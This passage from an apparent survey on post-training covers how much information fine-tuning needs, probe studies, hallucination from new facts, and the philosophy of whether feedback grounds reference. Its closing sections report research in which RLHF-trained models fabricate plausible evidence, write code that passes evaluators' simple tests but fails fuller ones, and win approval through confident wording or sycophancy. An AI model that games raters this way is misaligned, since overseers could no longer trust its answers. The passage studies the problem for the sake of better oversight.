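Without these programs, the three base models solved at most 29.6% of the math problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program brought it to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. A few hundred bytes can therefore bring most of a gain while the last few points need far more information, which also answers Raghavendra and colleagues.

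Post-training made good performance much easier to reach. The base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best math score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 1 kilobyte made little difference. The best score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, so post-training did more than make the old score easier to reach. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that the post-training data included training problems for this test, which may explain part of the effect.

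This definition measures how much information a task needs, but not what kind. The sentence 'In this office, "Friday" means Friday of next week' takes up 50 bytes, and a model could not have learned it from pretraining. A short addition can therefore be new and important knowledge. The small numbers also help explain InstructGPT's success, since its contractors' choices contained less information than an encyclopedia but enough to steer a model already trained on one.

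### When a model's answers ignore what it represents

The experiments described so far judged models mainly by what they wrote. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) also examined what models compute while reading. It tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, which was a chat message, part of a newspaper article or a summary of a textbook chapter.

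As a model reads, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. A probe is a simple classifier trained on those numbers. Laubrock recorded them for texts of known authorship and found weights that made their weighted sum high for AI texts and low for human ones. If the same weights also work on new texts, the numbers contain information about authorship in an easily accessible form. The model may not use that information, so Laubrock also asked each model directly and measured how much more probability it gave to the answer "AI" than to "human".

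To compare probes with answers, Laubrock used d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of sensitivity from the psychology of perception:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts this chance into standard deviations on a bell curve. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and gives a d′ of 0, while 0.76 gives about 1 and 0.24 gives about −1. A general leaning toward one answer doesn't affect d′, so it cannot make d′ negative. A model that calls every text human can still have a high d′ if it is less sure about the AI texts being human. A negative d′ occurs only if the model treats signs of human writing as signs of AI.

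The probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper pieces and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. For the models' own answers, d′ was mostly near zero and often below it. Post-training lowered it by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). It fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, although the size of the change varied considerably with the model, the kind of text and the wording of the question. Where developers had released intermediate versions, most of the fall came during training on demonstrations, and preference training added little. Showing a model 16 correctly labeled texts usually helped, but post-trained models still did worse than their base versions.

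The probes show that the models' answers did not reflect clues that were easy to find. They don't show that these models have a deep concept of AI authorship, because a classifier that only counted words did just as well. In the chats, most post-trained models treated long words and a formal style as signs of AI, perhaps because older assistants wrote that way. Larger models have the problem too. In a pilot test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 recognized at most 7% and 14%, respectively, of the chat messages they had written.

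Post-training also changed how much the models relied on what they were told. Laubrock told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. By the rules of probability, moving from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" by 2.77. The base models shifted too little, by 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six post-trained models shifted too much, by 3.67 to 10.93.

Post-training improved the answers on a different task, in which Laubrock asked models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes on the base models separated true statements from false ones perfectly, with a d′ of 4.54, the highest value this test could measure, but several of the base models answered badly.

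| Model | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The Gemma base models rarely gave either of the two expected answers, so their scores are less reliable. The answers from Apertus and OLMo 2 seem to have depended on whether the city and country matched, regardless of the word "not". Post-training hardly changed the answers to plain factual statements, where the base models' answers already reflected most of what a probe could find.

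The opposite results are likely due to the training data. The demonstrations for OLMo 2 included 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but Laubrock found none asking who had written a text. Laubrock tested this explanation by training copies of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations, with or without about 2,000 added demonstrations of judging who wrote a news article, each with a one-word answer. Without the added judgments, d′ on the newspaper pieces was −0.06. It rose to 2.18 with correct labels and stayed at −0.06 with random labels. On the textbook summaries, correct labels raised d′ from −0.12 to 1.39.

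The same correct labels made the model worse than chance on the chats (d′ = −0.58). Features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chats, but the model still treated them as signs of AI. A probe trained only on news in the base model predicted the model's answers on the chats fairly well (rank correlation 0.68). The labels had taught the model which of the patterns it already registered should count as "AI". This experiment did not reproduce the decline caused by OLMo 2's official post-training, so the source of that decline remains unknown.

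Laubrock's results only partly support the hypothesis. By the middle of the network, most of the change from post-training was at the question and the cue for an answer rather than at the text being judged. But earlier layers also contributed, and in OLMo 2 post-training changed how the model represented the negated statements themselves. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that training on demonstrations changes the final layers most. These findings are compatible, because the layers that change most need not matter most for a given judgment. When Zhao and colleagues trained only a model's middle layers, it solved 37.5% of math problems, compared with about 28% when they trained all its layers with the same method.

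### Teaching facts the model lacks

Demonstrations can also contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) found that training on such facts made a model state more falsehoods when answering from memory. One explanation is that these demonstrations also teach the model to state facts it hasn't learned. If a person writes a biography of an obscure composer who was absent from the pretraining data, training rewards the model for producing a birthplace and a date anyway. The model may then do the same for other composers who were absent from its training data. According to Becker and colleagues' summary, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation, that learning new facts disturbs the ones already stored.

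Becker and colleagues tried removing facts unfamiliar to the base model from 3,468 demonstrations written by volunteers. An AI model split each demonstration into separate claims and wrote five questions about every factual claim. The base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. By this measure, 79.4% of the factual claims were known. The AI model then rewrote the demonstrations without the unknown claims, or replaced them with a refusal if too little remained.

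They trained one model on the original demonstrations and another on the rewritten ones, and asked both for biographies of 500 people. The share of claims that a fact-checking program could confirm rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. However, the second model declined to answer 252 times, compared with 4 for the first. The number of unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, and the number of supported ones fell from 5,061 to 2,561. The second model mostly declined where the first had made things up, though it sometimes declined questions it could have answered. Its general abilities stayed about the same.

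In a more controlled test, Becker and colleagues kept the prompts and the number of refusals fixed and varied the share of known claims. When every factual claim in the training data was known, 51.8% of the claims in the biographies were supported, compared with 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. At least for this one small model, a mixture was therefore almost as harmful as demonstrations with only unknown claims. The comparison isn't perfect, because the demonstrations with unknown claims were also shorter.

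Models can still learn some new facts this way. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after a model's training data ended and trained it on one question about each. They then asked questions that required using the event, such as who is the father of the artist with Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023. The base model answered 37% correctly after this training. A copy that had first been trained to reason step by step answered 55% correctly. That copy did better, at 71%, when the event was in its prompt.

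### What each kind of feedback can carry

Demonstrations teach format with the least data, and about a hundred may be enough for a single task. A few thousand can also change which clues a model relies on when it answers a question, which can make its answers better or worse. Demonstrations can add facts too, but each unfamiliar fact also trains the model to state things it cannot recall. For large amounts of new information, continuing pretraining or putting documents in the prompt works better.

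Preference labels add few facts, since a label can mark a composer's birthplace as wrong without giving the right one. They are much better at selecting among things a model can already do, including declining to answer. Becker and colleagues tested published versions of OLMo 3 on the same 500 biographies. The model refused 9 times after training on demonstrations and 200 times after preference training, while the share of supported claims rose from 30.7% to 45.7%. Preference training could have produced both changes without supplying any biographical facts.

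Selection can be very valuable when pretraining has already covered the subject, as it probably has for widely discussed social norms. A rater can then bring out knowledge that the model has but does not use, much as post-training brought out the meaning of "not". If a custom has never been written down, the model has nothing for the rater to select, and someone has to describe it first.

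## Can feedback about truth make a model's words refer to the world?

Preference labels teach a model few facts, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the labels may still connect the model's words to the things they are about, which pretraining mostly does not do. They first posted this argument in 2023 and published a revised version in February 2026. It requires only that feedback favor some of the model's internal states over others because of what those states track, even if the feedback adds no knowledge.

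Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's sentence about uranium would be about uranium even if nobody read it. If ants crossing a beach happened to trace the shape of a sentence, the marks would mean something only to a person who read them. But a note that someone writes and then loses is still about its subject, even if nobody finds it. They call the note's kind of meaning "intrinsic" and look for its source in a model's internal states, which are the patterns of numbers it computes to produce each word.

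### Information and selection

Philosophers have long asked how a state of a brain can be about something. Coelho Mollo and Millière take a widely held answer and apply it to language models. On this answer, an internal state refers to a thing if it meets two conditions:

1. The state carries information about the thing, and the system uses that information.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information.

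Information here means a correlation that comes from a cause. Smoke carries information about fire because fires produce smoke, and every effect carries information about its causes in the same way. But smoke doesn't make a claim about fire and, unlike a belief or a sentence, it can't be mistaken. For example, smoke from a stage machine isn't a mistake about whether something is burning.

Selection explains how a state can be wrong. A heart makes noise and pumps blood, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept past animals alive and so explains why animals still have hearts. A heart that stops pumping has therefore failed at its function, even though nobody designed it. Similarly, certain cells in a mammal's brain respond to edges in what the animal sees, and evolution kept them because they did. Some optical illusions make these cells fire where there is no edge, and the cells then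 misrepresent what is there because they are failing at the task they were selected for. Philosophers call theories of this kind teleosemantics.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes the training of a language model as a form of artificial selection. It also notes that evolution works on random mutations, while training changes a model's numbers in whatever direction reduces the loss. This difference probably doesn't matter here, because the philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose theory Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on, counts both natural selection and learning from feedback as sources of function.

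### How a label could connect a model to uranium

A model trained only on text can meet the first condition because it is linked to the world indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. Similarly, most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any, but their words still refer to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the arrangement of words also reflects the world to some extent. For example, people tend to mention events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici".

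The second condition is harder to meet. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting the next token, whether or not the sentence is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that predicting tokens can also serve a further goal, as moving chess pieces serves the goal of winning, and that preference training can set such a goal. In their DPO example, judges choose between a model's answers based only on which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods, and training then favors the chosen answers.

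Suppose a judge compares two answers, "Uranium is denser than lead" and "Lead is denser than uranium." Both are good English and use the same words. A judge who looks up the densities will choose the first, so the label depends on a fact about the two metals. If one of the model's internal states carries information about uranium's density, and training increases that state's influence because it leads to answers like the first, then the state has acquired a function that it can fail to perform. By the two conditions, the state represents uranium's density, and a sentence it helps to produce is about uranium.

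Coelho Mollo and Millière think training for helpfulness and harmlessness could also make a model's words refer to the world, since whether an answer helps or harms someone depends on the world too. They think even training on demonstrations might be enough, but they treat factual accuracy as the clearest case.

The previous section's evidence suggests that post-training often changes which internal states affect an answer and creates few new ones. This is compatible with the argument, because selection can work on states that already exist. But a state can also survive because nothing in training selected against it. To show that training selected a state for the information it carries, researchers would have to show that the labels changed how much the model relied on it. Laubrock's experiment on authorship came close, since correct labels changed which patterns the model relied on and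 random labels did not. However, authorship is a property of texts, which a text-only model has direct access to.

The argument doesn't require the model to be accurate. An animal may flee from ten harmless rustles in the grass for every real predator, because missing one predator would be worse than running ten times for nothing, but it still has a predator detector. Likewise, a model that sometimes invents facts can have states whose function is to track facts. If it writes that lead is denser than uranium, the sentence is false because it is about lead and uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the claim to subjects in which preference training emphasized accuracy so, oddly, a single model might refer to things when it discusses chemistry but not when it discusses opera.

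### Could prediction alone be enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining can sometimes select for states that track the world. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. A model could memorize many descriptions, or it could track the situation and use that to predict what someone is likely to write. The second strategy needs much less storage, so training should favor it where possible.

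Their main example is Othello-GPT, one of the board-game models mentioned earlier. Li and colleagues trained it in 2023 to predict moves from transcripts of Othello, a game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. Nanda and colleagues then found that its internal numbers encoded each square as empty, "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. When they altered those numbers so that one of the opponent's discs counted as "mine", the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, which showed that the model was using its record of the board to predict moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this record has the function of tracking the game, because tracking the game made the predictions accurate.

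Ordinary writing lacks Othello's small board and strict rules. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that prediction can give a model any function that involves the world. If developers trained a model on a huge body of text in an invented language whose words meant nothing, it would probably still learn to predict that text well. Success at prediction therefore doesn't show that a model tracks anything outside the text. This is a good reason not to infer reference from fluency, but it doesn't rule out that a model trained on Othello transcripts tracks the board, since the patterns in those transcripts come from a board.

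A match between a model's internal states and the world isn't enough to make its words refer to the world either. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) points out that distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. That match wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies. A language model is a harder case because its states may match both the world and the statistics of text. When it names Warsaw as the capital of Poland, it could be relying on a record of which cities are capitals or of which words tend to appear together.

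Williams proposes an experiment that could distinguish these. Writers may mention Australia with Sydney, or Nigeria with Lagos, more often than with the actual capitals. Researchers could adjust a model's internal states to fit the true country-capital pairs more closely, then to fit the common pairs more closely, and see which change improves its performance more. Better performance would mean more probable text for a base model and more true answers for a model trained on human judgments of truth.

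Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They shifted two models' internal states for a city away from its real coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. But as Williams notes, they didn't test the rival explanation from word statistics. They also scored the answers for truth, although neither model had been through RLHF.

### Cameras and bodies

On this account, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. OpenAI's CLIP learned from captioned photographs, but its training rewarded it only for matching each picture to its caption, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states refer to anything beyond the data. Google's robot system SayCan uses a language model to break a request, such as help with a spilled drink, into steps that other software carries out. The language model never learned from whether the robot succeeded,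 so the robot's body added nothing to what the model's words refer to. Training on the outcomes of physical actions could add something.

The verdict on CLIP is in some tension with the argument from Othello. If a model can predict moves more efficiently by tracking a board, another can presumably match photographs to captions more efficiently by tracking dogs and bicycles. Coelho Mollo and Millière may therefore have to accept that CLIP refers to some things, or be less confident about Othello-GPT.

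Harnad takes nearly the opposite position in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), where he still requires a learner to acquire its first categories by trial and error, through its own senses and movements. Trial and error is a kind of selection, so the two sides agree on more than they first seem to. They disagree about whether a learner has to make its errors with actual apples or can make them in sentences about apples that someone else corrects.

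### Is preference training too small a change?

Grindrod also objects to the argument from preference training. Base models such as GPT-3 were already impressive, and their abilities are the reason anyone asks whether models mean what they write. Grindrod argues that it would be odd if a "relatively marginal procedure" at the end of training determined whether a model's words have meaning.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and meaning are separate. Simple animals have internal states that are about things, and a complex system could produce impressive output that is about nothing. This seems right. A signature adds little ink to a contract but changes what the contract does. A drawback of their position is that, unless pretraining is sometimes enough, they have to say that a base model's sentence "Paris is the capital of France" is not about Paris but becomes about Paris once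 the model has learned from some labels.

Duplicate models make this drawback clearer. In the well-known "Swampman" thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a living person. Swampman has no past, so no evolution or learning has given its brain states any function. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random starting numbers happen to equal those of a fully trained one. They accept that only the trained model would refer to anything, even though both would give the same answers. They also consider a model that only goes through pretraining and by luck ends up identical to a post-trained model. It would refer only to what pretraining can connect a model to.

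Some readers will take this as a refutation, since it makes reference depend on something no examination of the model could reveal. Others will compare the Swamp LLM to a perfect forgery of a banknote, which isn't money because of where it came from. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats Swampman as a serious challenge for theories based on evolution alone, but agrees with Shea that content can arise once such a system starts to learn from feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise think that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give the Swamp LLM's states functions. On either view of the Swamp LLM, the reference that feedback supplies adds no ability, because the duplicate has all the same abilities without it.

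### Is the connection only borrowed?

The most detailed criticism is Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (2026), which accepts that training is a real form of selection but questions what it selects for. A frog needs the flies that its internal states are about and goes hungry if it snaps at the wrong things, so the selection comes from its own contact with the world. A language model has nothing comparable at stake. Training keeps whatever produces acceptable text, and any contact with the world is made by the raters who judge that text. Cojocariu concludes that teleosemantics explains content only in systems that are already in contact with what they represent.

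Coelho Mollo and Millière can admit that the connection depends on other people. In their view, this dependence explains how a model's states came to be about uranium and is no reason to deny that they are. People acquire the word "uranium" in a similar way, often from a teacher who marks their answers right or wrong. Cojocariu's likely response is that a pupil has already learned words such as "hot" and "heavy" by touching and lifting things. This response relies on Harnad's requirement, and the theory of selection doesn't settle whether that requirement is correct.

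Cojocariu also compares a model's internal states to a photograph of a cat. He denies that the photograph refers to the cat, even though it preserves the cat's shape and colors and the cat helped to cause it. But a camera doesn't use its pictures to do anything, so the photograph fails the part of the first condition that requires use. Othello-GPT's record of the board meets that requirement, since altering the record changes the model's moves.

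Another of Cojocariu's examples concerns settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. In the settlers' language, "outside" soon comes to mean a deadly near-vacuum, and the meaning of "heavy" shifts because gravity is weaker. The model keeps suggesting that people step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on what the settlers write. This shows that the model's states, unlike people's, don't respond to changes in its surroundings, but it doesn't show that they are about nothing. Cojocariu calls the model a map of Earth carried to Mars, and such a map is still about Earth. Many current systems can search for new documents, so they might pick up the settlers' usage sooner, although still through text.

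These examples rest on a different idea of grounding. For Cojocariu, grounding consists in an organism's lived encounters with things, which language can refer to but not convey. If so, no test of a model's answers could detect grounding, and no feedback on text could supply it.

### Views on which feedback makes no difference

Some philosophers think that words can refer without any selection. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw on externalism, which holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. They imagine Luke, a student who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano. It wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though Gödel is the person who fits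 his only real belief on the subject.

Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they defer to people who can. A model's training text consists of words with histories like these, so its words may refer even if it has no experience of anything and no labels marking which statements are true. Mandelkern and Linzen think this depends on whether the model counts as a member of the community, which might require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. They don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer.

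Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with nothing but a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. Izzy learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and to hold ordinary conversations. They expect most people to accept that his words refer. Harnad's account seems to imply that they don't. However, Izzy has a body and feelings to connect some words to, and a language model may have neither.

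Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion using an idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Some users of a name can recognize its bearer and add new information about it, while others only pass on what they have heard. Everyone alive today is in the second group when they use the name "Aristotle", and a text-only model is in that group for everything it names. Its words still mean something, but only because people keep them connected to the world.

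If Mandelkern and Linzen or Grindrod are right, a model's words can refer without feedback about truth. Such feedback might still help a model qualify as a member of the community. Mandelkern and Linzen's main evidence that ChatGPT belongs is that it interacts in ordinary ways, which it learned to do largely in post-training. Their account is about words, while Coelho Mollo and Millière's is mainly about internal states, so both could be true. For example, Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano even if little in Luke's head tracks the man.

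Other researchers deny that meaning needs reference at all. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Piantadosi and Hill's view that the meaning of a concept such as "justice" or "prime number" lies mostly in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text.

Other philosophers hold that no causal history could be enough. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which takes its definitions from the philosopher John Searle, describes intrinsic aboutness as a relation between a subject and an object that means something to the subject. Without this relation, a state can have only the meaning people give it by interpreting it. On this view, labels could make a model's answers more accurate without making them about anything for the model itself.

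### Reference without understanding

Separating reference from understanding and consciousness resolves part of this disagreement. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only reference for language models. The cells that detect edges in a mammal's brain represent edges, but they don't understand what an edge is or know that they are detecting one. Similarly, a model could have a state that is about uranium without having a grasp of truth, experiences or a mind.

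Two readers' comments on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 blog post show how modest their claim is. One objected that a thermometer's reading follows the temperature although the thermometer understands nothing, which Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept. The other pointed out that engineers also tune simple controllers, such as one for holding an oven at a set temperature, so that their internal states guide successful behavior. If that tuning counts as selection, the controller's states are about temperature too. A defender of the theory can accept this, but then very simple machines have reference, and finding it in a model tells us little about how close the model is to a person.

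Researchers are more divided about whether models understand language. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense.

### Truth, or what raters believe?

Raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and Cojocariu stresses that the model receives only a score based on those beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a case from earlier work in which a robot hand was merely in front of a ball. The person watching thought the hand had grasped the ball and gave it positive feedback, and such feedback selects for behavior that looks successful.

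Williams explains that frogs snap at small dark things that fly past, but the habit lasted because those things were usually nutritious. That is why a frog makes a mistake when it swallows a pellet, which doesn't feed it. In RLHF, approval seems to play the role of food, and a model gets the same reward for a false answer its rater believes as it would for a true one.

A defender of the argument can reply that facts can help cause the approval. If a judge looks up the density of uranium before choosing, the density helps cause the label, and a different density would have led to a different choice. The judge's belief links the fact to the reward, much as light reaching the frog's eye links the fly to the snap. Williams similarly argues that RLHF can discourage false or unsuitable answers because they are false or unsuitable. This defense fails if the judge would have made the same choice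 whatever the facts were.

How often feedback fails to select for truth depends on whether raters make the same mistakes. Suppose they judge 100 questions and all share a false belief about the same five. An internal state that tracks the facts leads to the approved answer 95 times, while one that tracks the raters' beliefs leads to it 100 times, so training favors tracking their beliefs. If each rater is instead wrong about a different five, tracking the facts earns the most approval, because the model has no information about which rater will judge an answer. Selection for truth is therefore most plausible where raters check answers against something outside their own opinions, or at least where their errors are unrelated. Automatic checks avoid the problem for mathematics and code, but they can't test most claims about the world.

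Williams also imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but most people have not heard the news. "Warsaw" is still the most likely next word, and most raters would presumably still approve it. That answer is now a mistake if past training rewarded the model for naming real capitals, but still a success if training rewarded it for matching common belief. The history of the labels determines in principle which description is correct, but it may not be enough to decide in practice, because fact and belief agree on nearly all questions about capitals. Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's states track features that people have no concept for, perhaps a mixture of being true and being easy to confirm.

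Even if training selected only for agreement with raters, the model's states would be about what people believe as well as text. Those beliefs are part of the world, and they are themselves about Warsaw and uranium. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a model will describe things correctly than to doubt that it can refer to them. A model could refer to uranium and still have learned to say whatever its raters already thought about it.

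## What does a model learn when raters cannot tell what is true?

A preference label records which answer a rater thought was better when reading them. If the rater later finds out that the preferred answer was wrong, the label doesn't change. Raters who can't tell which of two answers is true have to choose on some other basis, such as the wording, and training then teaches the model to write answers that raters prefer on that basis.

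Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. One answer is correct but hedged: "Probably 1932, though some sources give an earlier date." The other is wrong but confident: "It opened in 1928." Raters who look up the date always choose the correct answer. Raters who don't look it up choose the confident one 70% of the time. If *c* is the share of raters who check, the correct answer wins this share of the labels:

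c + 0.3 × (1 − c) = 0.3 + 0.7c

If 40% of raters check, the correct answer gets 58% of the labels. If only 20% check, it gets 44%, and the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher. The correct answer gets a majority only if more than about 29% of raters check. This threshold rises if the confident wording is more attractive. If raters who don't check chose the confident answer 90% of the time, the threshold would be 44%.

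Reinforcement learning can turn a narrow majority in the labels into a near certainty. Suppose the starting model gives each of two answers half the time and the reward model fits the labels exactly. With 20% of raters checking and β = 1, the optimal model answers correctly 44% of the time, the same rate at which the labels favor the correct answer. With β = 0.1, which lets the model move further from its starting point, it answers correctly only 8% of the time. With 40% of raters checking and the same β of 0.1, it answers correctly 96% of the time.

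Collecting more labels wouldn't help, because it would only measure the 44% more precisely. Taking the majority vote of five raters would make things worse if 20% of raters check, because the correct answer would win only 39% of these votes. It would win 65% if 40% of raters check. Developers can't easily give more weight to the raters who checked, because the available data usually contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, and only sometimes identify the rater, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026).

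Some labels may not reflect any belief. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot when asked for one. In their analysis of existing RLHF data, leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

### The pull of confident wording

A rater with no time to check answers could do a little better than chance at picking correct ones by favoring those without hedges. In the tests in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0% of answers with a hedge were wrong, compared with 40.2% of answers without one. But if training rewards this preference, the model may learn to leave out hedges whether or not it is right, which would make hedging a less useful clue. It is already a weak one, since 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

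In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much confident wording can mislead raters. They gave five models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark any errors in the answers. They then checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | The researchers found them in |
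|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found they were the least accurate. The cautious answers were more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also checked only a few dozen answers in each style. Even so, the crowdworkers missed about nine in ten errors in the assertive answers.

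The raters' instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and a median of just over £13 an hour, so they probably spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two texts. They also marked more factual errors in answers that belonged to a different question, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression of an answer and let it influence all their other judgments of it.

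Factual errors also had little effect on overall scores. When a separate group of raters scored answers from 1 to 5, a refusal lowered the score far more than a factual error did. Assertiveness and overall quality scores were strongly correlated (0.68). Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model whose answers received similar scores. The two models differed in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that RLHF made Llama 2 more assertive.

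### More approval, but no more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train a model on fallible judgments. They used two models, each with 7 billion parameters. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For programming, they didn't have enough human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had tended to try two or three simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests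 available.

People then judged the results without knowing which version of a model had produced them. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

| Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
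|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more correct. With the Chatbot Arena reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). Wen and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong answers using only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so that rate can't have risen simply because the trained model failed on harder questions.

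The evaluators' comments help explain the change. Before RLHF, the model's made-up evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, it invented more plausible statistics and stuck to one side. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs now often passed. In one example, the model's program after RLHF passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while its program before RLHF had passed 58.3%. A model can also win approval without being right by agreeing with the user. Lambert describes this habit, called sycophancy, as a prominent failure of current RLHF.

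**Expert raters.** Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, well-motivated raters. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were already closer to this than most crowdworkers. The readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the model's programs after RLHF than on the original model's. Still, when the reward model was based on similar arguments, the readers' judgments after RLHF were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

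The raters may have lacked time more than skill. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, and the official answers came from people who had no time limit. Practice does help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that individual raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% as the group gained experience. Extra pay may help less, since *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference when people reviewed AI suggestions. Better raters will catch more errors, but they will still miss those that take more time to find than they have.

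### Do explanations help people spot errors?

Newer models usually explain their answers, which could make their errors easier to find. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested this by asking raters to judge whether an answer was correct, first from the answer alone and then with the model's explanation. They sorted the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the raters had judged it correctly without the explanation. They then averaged the raters' success with the explanation over the four groups:

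v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Each term is the share of correct judgments in one group. Because wrong answers count as much as right ones, a rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, even if the model is right 90% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tülu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, through post-training. Accuracy rose by up to 56 percentage points on school math, but *v* changed little, and for wrong answers it often fell after preference training. Some of the Tülu model's wrong math answers had looked right without an explanation. Raters who saw the explanation caught 71.7% of these after training on demonstrations but only 60.2% after DPO.

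Larger models did no better. Zhu and colleagues also tested Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok-4, and the most accurate models tended to have the lowest *v*. Their explanations aren't necessarily more deceptive, because an accurate model gets only the harder questions wrong, and errors on those are harder to spot anyway. Sorting answers by how raters judged them without an explanation only partly corrects for this.

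Most of the raters were also AI models. Their judgments agreed moderately well with those of 19 students. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one, so the explanations didn't help them, though the difference is small.

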